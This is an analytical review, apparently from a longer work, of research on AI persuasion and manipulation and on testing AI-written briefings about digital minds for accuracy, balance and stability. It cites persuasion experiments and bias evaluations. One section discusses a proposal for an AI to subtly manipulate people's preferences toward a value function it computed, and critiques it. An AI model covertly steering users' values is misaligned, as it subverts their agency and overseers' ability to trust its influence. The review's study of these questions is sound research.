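The open advocate is a problem for any account of manipulation that relies on secrecy. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. Readers of the advocate's briefing know that something is missing, which should make them more careful, but they don't know what it is. If the learner records their answers immediately, it learns as little about how they would weigh the missing objection as it does from the steering explainer's readers.

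### What a teacher owes a pupil who can't yet object

Schools also explain unfamiliar subjects to people who haven't yet formed views on them. Philosophers of education have tried to identify indoctrination by the teacher's aim, the method, the content, and the pupil's resulting state of mind, typically a belief held so firmly that no evidence could shift it. Method alone can't identify it, because small children can't assess the reasons for most of what they learn and have to take it on trust. A common view in the field is that such teaching is legitimate if it also equips pupils to question it later.

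Adults who hear about digital minds for the first time can reason well, but they may lack the concepts they need to object. Someone who has never imagined that a copy of a digital mind might vote won't ask how copying could affect elections. An AI system that aims to educate should therefore supply objections its readers couldn't have raised themselves. It should also say which questions are in dispute, such as whether a copy is a new person, instead of teaching one answer as settled.

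Schools have years to fill in what early lessons leave out, and pupils also learn from other teachers. Someone briefed by an AI may record an answer minutes later. An explainer with good motives can therefore reasonably leave out voting rules in the first of ten lessons, but not if it asks for a view at the end of that lesson and a government drafts a law from the replies.

### Asking people afterwards

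Perhaps the people who received the briefing should decide whether it was fair. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes rational persuasion as influencing people through honest and rational arguments, so that they "authentically endorse" their new beliefs. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users after a change whether they approve of it, which would base the verdict on what people say they want.

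But successful manipulation can produce both the change and the person's approval of it. As Byrnes notes, a brainwashed person would by definition be very happy to have been brainwashed. Bob, whom an AI led to believe conspiracy theories, would say the AI had opened his eyes. The steering explainer's readers will probably approve of their briefing too, since they don't know what it left out.

It would be better for a researcher to tell people which objection the briefing left out, and why, before asking whether they still hold their view and whether they mind how they came to it. According to Susser and colleagues, people who learn that someone has manipulated them feel played. If most participants felt played, that would be good evidence against the briefing.

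If people learn what a briefing left out and don't mind, that is weaker evidence than if they disapprove. The disclosure is itself a briefing, and someone could slant it. People may also have grown attached to an opinion, or the original briefing may have changed what they care about so much that the omission no longer bothers them. Disapproval can also mislead. Someone who learns that copied minds might suffer in large numbers may wish they hadn't, even though the lesson was honest. A company that asks its own users whether it influenced them well has an interest in the answer.

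Byrnes thinks people should ideally judge a change to their preferences before it happens rather than in hindsight. This protects them from approval that the AI has manufactured, but they can't yet assess ideas they haven't met. They can still judge the method in advance, for example by deciding whether they want to hear the best case against each option. Their approval means most when they chose the method beforehand and still accept it after learning what the AI did.

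### Nudging people towards their own values

In his research agenda, Armstrong expects that if an AI worked out a person's utility function and announced "This is what you really prefer", almost everyone would answer "No!", because people reject values imposed on them. He suggests letting people help construct the function, which would make them more willing to accept it. He also writes that if we were confident that the result was fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it.

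When a reader asked why anyone would want this, Armstrong replied that human preferences are inconsistent, and that people would probably insist their true preferences differed subtly from the ones the AI announced. The reader took this to mean that the manipulation would compensate for rebellious impulses, and wondered why people shouldn't act on them and change the result if they wanted to. They might learn over time that being capricious with their AI didn't serve them well. If they discovered it was manipulating them, they might rebel more and trust it less.

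The reader's objection is about consequences, so it might not apply to an AI that nobody caught. A more basic problem is that the refusal may be informative. Someone who says "No!" might be contrary, or might have noticed that the AI got them wrong, and the AI can't tell which if it treats every refusal as an impulse to overcome. Once the AI has moved the person, their agreement is no longer evidence that it was right. The arbitrary choices in Armstrong's method make this worse, because slightly different choices could have produced another function, and the AI could have moved the same person towards that one.

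On the hidden-influence account, this would be manipulation even if the AI had described the person's values perfectly. Letting people help build the result avoids most of the problem, because they can see what the AI proposes and refuse it.

### Definitions in use in 2026

Researchers who need to measure manipulation have mostly combined the older accounts. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) starts from covert optimisation for an objective that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. It adds exploiting vulnerabilities and tailoring to the individual, but doesn't require every feature, and treats manipulation as a matter of how far an action subverts someone's agency. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, says only that manipulation *often* works covertly. These definitions would place the steering explainer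 on a scale, which suits the case better than a yes or no, but they leave open how far along it an explainer may go. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks do not yet reliably distinguish beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

Some AI developers have now published standards on manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the methods behind the manipulation results in the company's Gemini 3 model card, a document released with the model. They separate *process harm*, which occurs whenever an AI tries to subvert someone's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. They note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI refer to harmful manipulation or related ideas in model cards or in specifications of how their models should behave.

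The distinction affects which cases a rule can cover. The EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. A slanted briefing about digital minds would seldom meet that condition, because the harm to any one reader is small and may lie decades away. A rule about process could apply immediately, but someone would have to judge what the AI was trying to do. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for an AI's intention, including its designers' aims, the product's purpose, and foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects seem the most promising for briefings, because a developer can find out how an omission affects people's answers without knowing why the AI made it.

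A test for manipulation can miss the effect of leaving information out. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked to an AI that argued for one side with a control group who read information cards, which the researchers had also chosen to favour one side. The comparison can show what a conversation adds to one-sided information, but not the effect of the one-sidedness itself, because it was present in both groups.

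## How far do conversations with AI move people's values?

Developers can tell an AI to persuade people, give it a slant its users don't know about, or ask it only to help users think. Researchers have tested all three, but the main experiment on digital minds used only an AI told to persuade.

### Four rounds about digital humans

In that experiment, researchers recruited 400 Americans online, matched to the national population by age, gender and politics, and analysed the answers of 397. Participants first read a description of "digital humans", complete computer simulations of people's bodies and brains. According to the description, digital humans would have exactly the same capacity for suffering and pleasure as biological humans. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how intelligent digital humans would be compared with typical people, how capable of suffering they would be, and how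 bad it would be to harm one. They answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person to discuss one of the two beings with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Over four rounds, the model tried to persuade them that harming this being would be as bad as harming a typical human. Afterwards, participants saw their earlier answers and could change them. The last column gives Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary.

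| Being discussed | Rating | Before | After | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital humans | Badness of harm | 44.4 | 56.9 | 0.59 |
| | Capacity to suffer | 53.7 | 63.7 | 0.48 |
| | Intelligence | 76.6 | 80.3 | 0.30 |
| Chimpanzees | Badness of harm | 83.9 | 87.6 | 0.36 |
| | Capacity to suffer | 87.3 | 90.0 | 0.21 |
| | Intelligence | 57.2 | 64.5 | 0.37 |

Before the conversation, people thought that harming a digital human would be less than half as bad as harming a biological one, and much less bad than harming a chimpanzee. Their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 points on the question about harm. Many evidently didn't believe the description, since anyone who accepted it should have rated the digital human's capacity to suffer at 100, and the average was 54.

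Doubt about sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, seems to explain much of this low concern. Each extra point on the suffering scale was associated with about 0.65 more points on the harm scale, compared with only 0.12 for each extra point of intelligence. On that basis, the 10-point rise in the suffering rating would account for about 6.5 points of the 12.5-point rise in the harm rating. This estimate is rough because a pattern across people may not hold when one person changes their mind.

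By the researchers' own estimate, changes in the suffering rating accounted for 5.92 points of the effect for chimpanzees and 0.60 for digital humans. The first figure is larger than the whole rise for chimpanzees, which was 3.7 points, and the second would mean that doubt about sentience had almost no influence on the result for digital humans. The figures would make much more sense the other way round, so they may have been swapped.

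If doubt about sentience is the explanation, the conversation may have changed a belief more than a value. People may have thought all along that suffering matters, and become readier to accept that a digital human could suffer. This corrected a mistake within the thought experiment, because the description had already established that a digital human could. In reality, nobody knows whether a simulated brain would feel anything, and the new ratings alone wouldn't allow a learner to separate people's views on whether suffering matters from their views on whether a digital human can suffer.

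Some participants may also have raised their ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The comparison group doesn't rule this out. The researchers calculated the effect on concern for digital humans by comparing people who had discussed digital humans with people who had discussed chimpanzees. Nobody had pressed the chimpanzee group to care more about digital humans, so that group had no reason to think the researchers wanted higher ratings on that question. The researchers accept that the wish to please them probably explains some or much of the result. They planned to question the same people again about a month later, but the ratings in the table were collected only minutes after the conversation.

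Participants rated the model's respectfulness 6.4 out of 7 on average, and those who gave higher ratings changed their views more. Respect may have made the model more persuasive, or people may have rated it higher because it persuaded them.

### Moral judgments two weeks later

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, also told a chatbot to persuade people, but about everyday wrongs. They recruited 53 participants, with an average age of 23, at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight cases from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one case, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. In another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

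After rating each case, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the cases, the chatbot argued for a more lenient view if the person's rating was above 5 and for a stricter one if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. For the other four, a second chatbot made small talk about topics such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each case again immediately after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the cases a third time 14 to 16 days later.

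| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Made small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings don't support Teng and colleagues' claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. Neither of the later changes was statistically significant. Between the second and third ratings, the average fell by 0.17 points both for the cases where the chatbot had argued for leniency and for the cases where it had made small talk.

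A more serious worry is regression to the mean. Someone who happens to give an unusually high rating will tend to give a lower one next time, whatever happens in between. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same directions they would tend to drift anyway. Taken together, the small-talk cases don't show the size of this drift, because they mix high and low first ratings, whose opposite drifts largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses excluded this explanation. A simple check would be to sort the small-talk cases by first rating too and measure how far each group moved.

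Sorting the cases also makes the effects look bigger. Immediately after the conversations, Teng and colleagues report a *d* of 1.58 for stricter judgments and between 0.74 and 0.83 for more lenient ones. But *d* is the shift divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, and ratings that are all below 5, or all above it, vary less than a mixed set, which makes *d* larger. Dividing instead by the standard deviation of the small-talk ratings, about 1.25 points, gives effects of about 1.0 and 0.4, which are still substantial for five minutes of conversation.

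The experiment measured judgments of particular cases, although the paper's title refers to moral values. The researchers chose cases that people in a pilot study found moderately immoral and were not very sure about, with average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. Firm convictions would probably be harder to change. The conversations had a small overall effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer immediately afterward, and this effect had disappeared two weeks later, though people who had heard arguments for strictness did want more punishment by then.

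Because participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, Teng and colleagues conclude that the participants weren't aware of the influence. This is indirect evidence at best, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing with them and still like it.

Other experiments suggest that AI systems can be persuasive on familiar subjects. Teng and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on 30 political issues when it had personal information about the people it was trying to persuade. In another they cite, conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

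### A shift without a recommendation

An explainer is supposed to inform people without arguing for anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested something closer to this with 200 American adults in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. The researchers told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason about a dilemma but never recommends a decision or argues for a value.

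Each participant went through three rounds. In each round they read a real dilemma from an online advice forum, wrote advice to the poster, and filled in a third of a questionnaire about their own values. Every dilemma involved a conflict between personal interests and obligations to others. In one, a person was choosing between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. Nobody used AI in the first or third round. In the second, 150 people discussed the dilemma with one of the three models before writing their advice, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

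The questionnaire describes people with various priorities, and participants rate how much each one resembles them, from 1 to 6. The researchers combined the answers into a score for personal focus:

(4*OC* + 3*SE*) / 7 − (5*CO* + 5*ST*) / 10

*OC* is openness to change, *SE* is self-enhancement (achievement and power), *CO* is conservation (security, tradition and conformity), and *ST* is self-transcendence (concern for other people and nature). Each is the person's average rating of those values minus their average rating across the whole questionnaire, so the score reflects which values matter more to them than others. It is zero if personal and social values matter equally.

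All groups started on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second round, the score had risen more in the groups that talked to an AI than in the group that read the text, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 for Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (*d* = 0.37). Most of the change was in self-enhancement. Achievement and power became more important to people by comparison, but they didn't report caring much less about others.

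These values of *d* are calculated using the spread of the first scores as the divisor. By the same method, concern for digital humans rose by about 0.35. The two experiments measured very different things, so this doesn't show that a thinking partner is as influential as a persuader. But it suggests that telling a model not to make recommendations doesn't guarantee a negligible effect.

By the end of the third round, the AI groups' differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. This is what the paper means by "temporary". The whole session typically took about 29 minutes, so the shift had faded within minutes. From the second round to the third, personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 in the AI groups and rose by 0.11 in the reading group. The reading group's rise accounts for about a third of the narrowing.

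The cause of the shift is unclear. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so extra time to think may have contributed. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models reflect the individualism of the Western societies whose values they tend to express. This would explain why all three models moved people in the same direction, but the experiment didn't test it. Or perhaps a long discussion of somebody's career or plans to leave home makes people think about their own ambitions. The researchers didn't score which side the advice favoured, so we don't know whether the shift changed what people recommended.

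Participants rated all three models favourably, and their ratings didn't predict how far their values shifted. Their advice reused words and ideas from their own conversations, but it didn't become detectably more similar across participants. A developer who looked only for increasingly uniform answers would therefore have missed the change in values.

### Lasting judgments and fading priorities

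The two 2026 papers measured different things, which may explain why their findings on how long influence lasts seem to conflict. Teng and colleagues asked again about the cases people had discussed, so participants could remember the view they had reached about the teacher with the ruler. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values after a new dilemma, when participants had no earlier conclusion to recall. Neither study measured both, so both results could be right. A conversation could have a lasting effect on someone's judgment of one case but only a brief effect on their general values.

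Even a brief effect matters when a system learns from people's answers. Suppose a conversation about digital minds makes personal freedom seem more important for ten minutes, and the AI asks about free copying during that time. The answer stays in the data even if the person's priorities later return to normal. Rahman and colleagues similarly warn that when a system uses a language model to elicit values, a profile collected straight after a conversation may partly reflect what the conversation brought to mind.

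### Slanted writing assistants

Some AI systems influence people while helping with another task. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) reports that Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. These participants were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

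A later, larger study by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, included two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after the writing task, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people didn't accept the suggested text. This figure is best treated as approximate because it comes from a news aggregator's summary.

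Rahman and colleagues note in their review of the study that most participants didn't notice the influence and that warning them didn't reduce it. Attitudes also moved more when the assistant was interactive than when people saw the same suggestions as fixed text. This suggests that a chatbot could influence people more than a leaflet with the same content, and it fits Rahman and colleagues' own finding that conversations shifted values more than reading did.

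The warnings failed, which suggests that the open advocate's disclosure may not work either, since the advocate discloses its bias without revealing the argument it has left out. A warning that named that argument might work better, but it would also partly correct the briefing by supplying some of what was missing.

People had probably heard arguments about the death penalty long before the experiment, and a slanted assistant still shifted their views. The shifts might be even larger on digital minds, which most people have heard much less about. But autocomplete suggests the next few words of an argument somebody is already writing, and people who have no argument to begin with might respond differently. The attitude surveys followed the writing task in the same study, so they don't show whether the new opinions lasted.

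### Value judgments in real conversations

Experiments can show that AI can move people's judgments, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model classified the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

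One category was "value judgment distortion potential", in which a user hands moral judgments over to the AI, so that its values could displace the user's own. A conversation counted as severe if the user did this systematically. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, puts severe cases at about 1 in 2,100 conversations. Moderate cases were about 1 in 210, and mild ones about 1 in 70. At 100 million conversations a day, a volume that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, about 48,000 a day would be severe.

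Most of these conversations were about people in the user's life. Users asked whether a partner was manipulative or whether they were in the wrong themselves, the AI gave a confident verdict, and the users seldom disagreed. The AI usually gave these verdicts at the user's request.

These figures count opportunities for influence and don't show that anyone's values changed. Sharma and colleagues detected no case in the December sample in which a user had made a value judgment that wasn't their own. But their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation, so this is weak evidence that it never happened. The severity ratings are also approximate. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a person might rate a case as moderate that the classifier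 rated as severe.

The classification would also miss the kind of shift that Rahman and colleagues found. It gives its lowest rating, "none", to an AI that offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values. Rahman and colleagues told their models to behave in roughly that way, and people's priorities still moved. The 1 in 2,100 figure therefore estimates how often people systematically let an AI make moral judgments for them, not how often conversations with AI change people's values.

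In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had made value judgments or taken actions that went against their own values. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, but the pattern adds to the doubts about asking people right after a briefing whether it was fair.

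### Persuading, slanting and explaining

The experiments differ in what the AI had to do, and also in what each could have detected.

| The AI's task | Subject | Comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | Digital humans and chimpanzees | People who discussed the other being | Straight after |
| Persuade (Teng and colleagues) | Everyday wrongs | Cases followed by small talk | 14 to 16 days later |
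| Suggest slanted text (the experiment Waldron describes) | Social media | People who wrote without AI | After the writing task |
| Help people think, without recommending anything (Rahman and colleagues) | Personal dilemmas | People who read a fixed AI-written text | One task later |

The only AI tested on digital minds had instructions to persuade, and none of these experiments concerned life without necessary work. Participants read a description of digital humans before giving their first ratings, so the 12.5-point rise in concern for digital humans measures only what persuasion added to that description. The description itself may have had a larger or smaller effect. The rise therefore can't be treated as an upper limit on the effect of an AI that explains without trying to change anyone's mind.

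The experiment with the thinking partner measured only what a conversation added to an AI-written text. Its dilemmas also came from ordinary life. Participants already knew what a job, a partner and a family were, so the models didn't have to teach them a concept before they could answer.

It is also unclear whether a change in these ratings would change anyone's view on policy. Someone who comes to think that digital humans can suffer might oppose unrestricted copying, because it could create more victims, or support it, because a being that matters should be free to have descendants. The researchers asked how bad it would be to harm a digital human, but did not ask about copying or voting.

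To isolate an explanation's effect, researchers would need to compare people who have heard it with people who haven't. But many in the second group would have no settled view on free copying.

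## How can an explanation be tested for neutrality?

Many people have no settled view on digital minds until somebody explains the idea, so a group that has heard nothing makes a poor baseline. Researchers can instead compare groups that have heard different explanations. First they need to decide what would make an explanation neutral, and the word covers at least three properties:

- *Accuracy*: the statements in the briefing are true.
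- *Balance*: the briefing gives the competing positions comparable space, evidence and detail.
- *Stability*: people's answers stay about the same when somebody changes the presentation but not the information.

A briefing can have one of these properties and lack another. The family briefing on copying contains no false statements but leaves out elections, so it is accurate but unbalanced. A briefing that falsely claimed that every copied mind suffers might produce the same opposition however it was ordered or worded, so it would be stable but inaccurate.

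People disagree about what accuracy requires, so it is harder to check than it sounds. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 written answers, from people in 75 countries, about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Some of these people wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views included. Experts disagree about whether a copy is a new person, so a briefing on that question could meet one of these standards but not another.

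### Carbon capture in the Netherlands

Dutch researchers have a procedure for briefing people before asking their opinion, called the Information-Choice Questionnaire. Its inventors first used it in the 1980s to ask how the country should generate electricity. De Best-Waldhober, Daamen and Faaij (2009), in *Informed Public Opinions on CO2-Capture and Storage Technologies*, describe how they applied it to carbon capture, which means trapping carbon dioxide from fuel and storing it underground. Few people in the Netherlands knew much about this at the time. The researchers prepared the briefing in five steps:

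1. Three specialists helped define the question, which was which carbon-capture option would be best for cutting Dutch emissions by 20% by 2030. They chose six options.
2. The researchers interviewed fourteen experts and reviewed the literature. Seven experts checked the resulting document.
3. The team rewrote the document in everyday language, leaving out consequences that a separate committee agreed were less important.
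4. They tried the text on 23 teenagers with a low level of education and 100 ordinary adults, then revised it.
5. The committee judged the final text valid, impartial and even-handed.

In late 2004, 995 people completed the questionnaire on a computer at home. For each option they read about 8 to 12 consequences, such as the price of energy or the need for new pipelines, and rated each one from −9 (a very big disadvantage) to +9 (a very big advantage). They then graded the option from 1 to 10, as in Dutch schools, where 6 is a bare pass. The average grades ranged from 5.94 to 6.51. Depending on the option, 1.4% to 6.4% of people found it so unacceptable that they would consider taking action against it.

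The full report of the study, *Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation* by de Best-Waldhober and Daamen (2006), also covers 327 people who answered a more traditional survey without the full descriptions. Between 60% and 91% had never heard of a given option, but 63% to 77% graded it anyway. The researchers asked for the grades again within twelve minutes, after giving people either a little information or an irrelevant task. The first grades explained only 9% of the variation in the second. After the irrelevant task, which the report calls annoying, the average grade fell for four of the six options.

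This is strong evidence against skipping the briefing, because a learner that recorded those first grades would have had almost nothing useful to learn from. But the study also contains several signs that the briefing influenced the grades people gave after it.

### What the committee's approval didn't cover

The committee approved a text that describes fuel cells as "relatively cost-efficient, quiet and clean". When the text explains that fuel cells would reduce acid pollution, it lists dying trees, damaged monuments and the extinction of species. When it explains that they would need many new pipelines, it mentions only the inconvenience of the digging. People rated the reduction in pollution 6.1 and the need for pipelines −2.6. The difference may be reasonable, since extinction is worse than roadworks. But the researchers varied only the order of the options, not their descriptions, so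 the results don't show how much the vivid list affected the ratings.

The order in which people read about the options affected how they rated some of them. The researchers used three orders, and one option, a way of making hydrogen for vehicles, averaged 6.9 among people who read about it first and 6.15 among people who read about it last. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen call this a small effect by the usual statistical convention, and say that averaging over the three orders removes it. However, the difference of 0.75 is larger than the overall difference of 0.57 between the highest-rated and lowest-rated of the six options.

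Averaging across orders also helps only if each option appears in each position, which three orders didn't allow. The lowest-rated option, extracting methane from coal beds, came fifth in two of the orders and second in the other. It scored about 5.8 when it came fifth and 6.23 when it came second, and the higher score would have put it level with one of the coal options. Its lowest rating may therefore be partly due to the order of presentation.

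The choice of options probably had a bigger effect. In 2004, all the participants compared one kind of carbon capture with another. A second study, *How the Dutch evaluate CCS options* (de Best-Waldhober, Daamen and colleagues, 2008), gave 971 people a choice of seven ways to cut emissions, including wind power, biomass and energy efficiency. The two carbon-capture options averaged 5.34 and 5.92, while similar options had scored between 6.23 and 6.51 in 2004. Wind scored 7.15. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to the comparison with more popular alternatives.

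That explanation is plausible, but the two studies also differed in other ways. They took place two and a half years apart, and representatives of Greenpeace and WWF helped with the second. The committee that approved the 2004 text had two members from Shell and several from government ministries, but none from an environmental group, although the researchers had consulted one such group earlier. One member had also helped choose the six options. None of this shows that the text was slanted, but the finding that experts considered it even-handed depends on which experts the researchers asked.

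Ratings can help show whether a briefing is missing arguments. If it covers everything people care about, their ratings of the separate consequences should predict their overall grade fairly well. In 2004 the ratings explained between 16% and 35% of the variation in grades, depending on the option. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen suggest that the text may have lacked arguments that mattered to people, or that people hadn't quite made up their minds. People also rated deaths and accidents in coal mines as a serious disadvantage, at −5.41 for one option, but this rating had no relationship with the grade they gave the technology. Readers can therefore agree that an objection is serious without it affecting their answer.

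The conclusion is worded differently in the two papers, which changes its meaning. In the short paper, people are likely to "accept" each option, while in the abstract of the journal article, *Informed and uninformed public opinions on CO2-capture and storage technologies* (2009), they "reluctantly agree".

### Briefing materials in deliberative polls

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, rely more on opponents to do the checking. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and send the participants a briefing that an advisory group, including people from different sides, has already reviewed. Participants then discuss the issue in moderated small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the survey again, often having changed their minds.

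Opponents on an advisory group have a motive to notice omissions that a neutral expert might miss. They may also bargain, with each side agreeing to cut its strongest paragraph if the other does the same. Because participants talk to each other and to experts before the final survey, the change in their answers reflects the whole event, not only the briefing. To measure the briefing's effect, organisers would have to randomly assign participants to different approved briefings and compare the groups' answers before any discussion started.

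### Changing the presentation on purpose

An AI can easily produce many versions of a briefing, so researchers could test stability far more thoroughly than the Dutch team did. The simplest test is to change the order of the topics. Half the participants read about the suffering of copied minds before the growth in their numbers, and the other half read about the growth first. If support for free copying differs between the two groups, order is influencing it.

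Researchers can also replace loaded terms, for example by changing "offspring" to "additional instance" throughout, or change the analogy, comparing copying to immigration in one version and to printing in another. These tests are harder to interpret because a stability test assumes that both versions carry the same information, which is often disputed in the case of digital minds. If answers change, critics and defenders of the wording can disagree about whether it misled people or informed them.

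A more demanding test compares explainers that different teams have built independently. If every team starts from the same fact sheet, the comparison shows the effect of presentation. Letting each team choose its own facts also shows the effect of selection, which may be the larger of the two for unfamiliar futures. Even chatbots from rival companies may not be independent enough for this test, because they may have been trained on the same few articles about digital minds.

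All these tests need more people than researchers might expect. With 400 people reading each of two versions, and support near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a real shift of 5 points could easily be missed. To have an 80% chance of detecting that shift, researchers would need about 1,600 people per version. A small study that finds no difference is poor evidence that views are stable across versions. Averages can also be equal when groups of readers have moved in opposite directions, as happened when a balanced text on nanotechnology made people with different values disagree more.

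### Four briefings and one average

Suppose researchers give four briefings on free copying to 400 people each. All four are accurate. Two compare copying with having children and two compare it with duplicating software, and within each pair one starts with the benefits and the other with the risks. These are the (invented) levels of support for free copying:

| | Benefits first | Risks first |
|---|---|---|
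| Compared with having children | 62% | 55% |
| Compared with duplicating software | 41% | 38% |

The average is 49%. Someone who pooled all 1,600 answers would calculate a sampling error of a little over 1 point and report that the public is almost evenly divided.

But each of the four figures has a sampling error of only about 2.5 points. If the briefings made no difference, the figures should have a standard deviation of roughly that size. Their actual standard deviation is about 11 points, so nearly all of the variation comes from the briefings.

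The 49% average therefore depends partly on which briefings the researchers chose. It would be 53% without the last briefing and 45% without the first. Recruiting ten times as many people would shrink the average's sampling error to about 0.4 points but would not reduce its dependence on the choice of briefings. If the four briefings were a random sample of all reasonable briefings, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 points, giving a range from 31% to 67%. Even this range is too optimistic, because nobody has a list of all reasonable briefings to sample from.

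The layout of the experiment helps separate the influence of the analogy from that of the order, which would not have been possible if the four briefings had differed in a dozen ways at once. Averaging across each row gives 58.5% for the comparison with children and 39.5% for the comparison with software, a difference of 19 points. Averaging down each column gives a 5-point difference for order. Each difference has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so the analogy clearly matters, while the evidence about order is borderline.

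The experiment still can't show which briefing is wrong. Perhaps the comparison with children made people overlook elections, or the comparison with software made them forget that a copy might be a person. The true share of "informed" support, if there is one, could be near 62%, near 38% or outside that range. The average isn't a safe compromise either, since averaging a good briefing with three bad ones doesn't make the result more neutral.

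### Quizzes and advocates

Measuring comprehension separately from preference can help show why the groups' preferences differ. Everyone in the four-briefing experiment would take the same quiz, including questions about facts their own briefing omitted, such as whether copies could swing an election. Suppose 85% of the software group answer that question correctly but only 30% of the family group do. The researchers could then tell both groups what they missed and repeat the quiz and the preference question. If the 19-point gap in preferences closes, the missing facts probably caused it. If it persists even though both groups now pass the quiz, the analogy is a more likely cause.

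Skipping the second stage and comparing only the people who passed the quiz would be a mistake. Those who worked out the point about elections from a briefing about families were probably already thinking about politics, so they aren't comparable with people who read that point directly.

Researchers can test whether a briefing describes a position fairly, which a factual quiz doesn't show, by asking people who hold that position. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a similar goal, called the Ideological Turing Test, which is that the company's chatbot should describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise and support. Supporters of free copying and supporters of licensing would each read the case for their own position and say whether they accept it as theirs.

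A briefing could be slanted even if both sides accept the accounts of their own views, because one account might be longer, come first or include the only story about a realistic person. Advocates also have a reason to demand more. Asking them to mark the sentence they reject and write a replacement would make their objections easier to judge. When the subject is digital minds, the beings most affected by the rules may also not exist yet, so they can't review the account of their interests.

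### Paired prompts

AI developers already run automated tests of balance, mostly on politics. Anthropic's method uses *paired prompts*, two requests on the same topic from opposing sides. One might ask for an essay supporting a party's healthcare policy, and the other for an essay supporting its rival's. Another AI model then grades the two responses together on whether they are similar in depth, engagement and evidence, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the chatbot refused either request.

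Anthropic published results for 1,350 pairs on 150 topics in November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Scores for acknowledging the other side were much lower, and the highest was Claude Opus 4.1's, at 46% of its responses. A chatbot can therefore score well on even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays. That is reasonable when people ask for essays, but someone hearing about digital minds for the first time will usually receive only one of the two, so how often a model mentions objections matters more for them. Anthropic has continued to measure this, and reports that Claude Opus 4.8 acknowledged opposing perspectives substantially more often than Opus 4.7.

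OpenAI tests single requests instead of pairs. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, ranging from neutral to emotionally charged. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, a version of GPT-5 scored each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased), based on signs such as personal opinions, lopsided coverage and amplification of the user's stance. OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on charged ones. The Decoder adds that strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than conservative ones.

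The neutral prompts most resemble a first briefing, so OpenAI's result is mildly reassuring. But both companies grade texts rather than measure their effect on readers. People's priorities shifted in the experiment with "thinking partners" that gave no recommendations, even though a grader might well have judged those conversations balanced.

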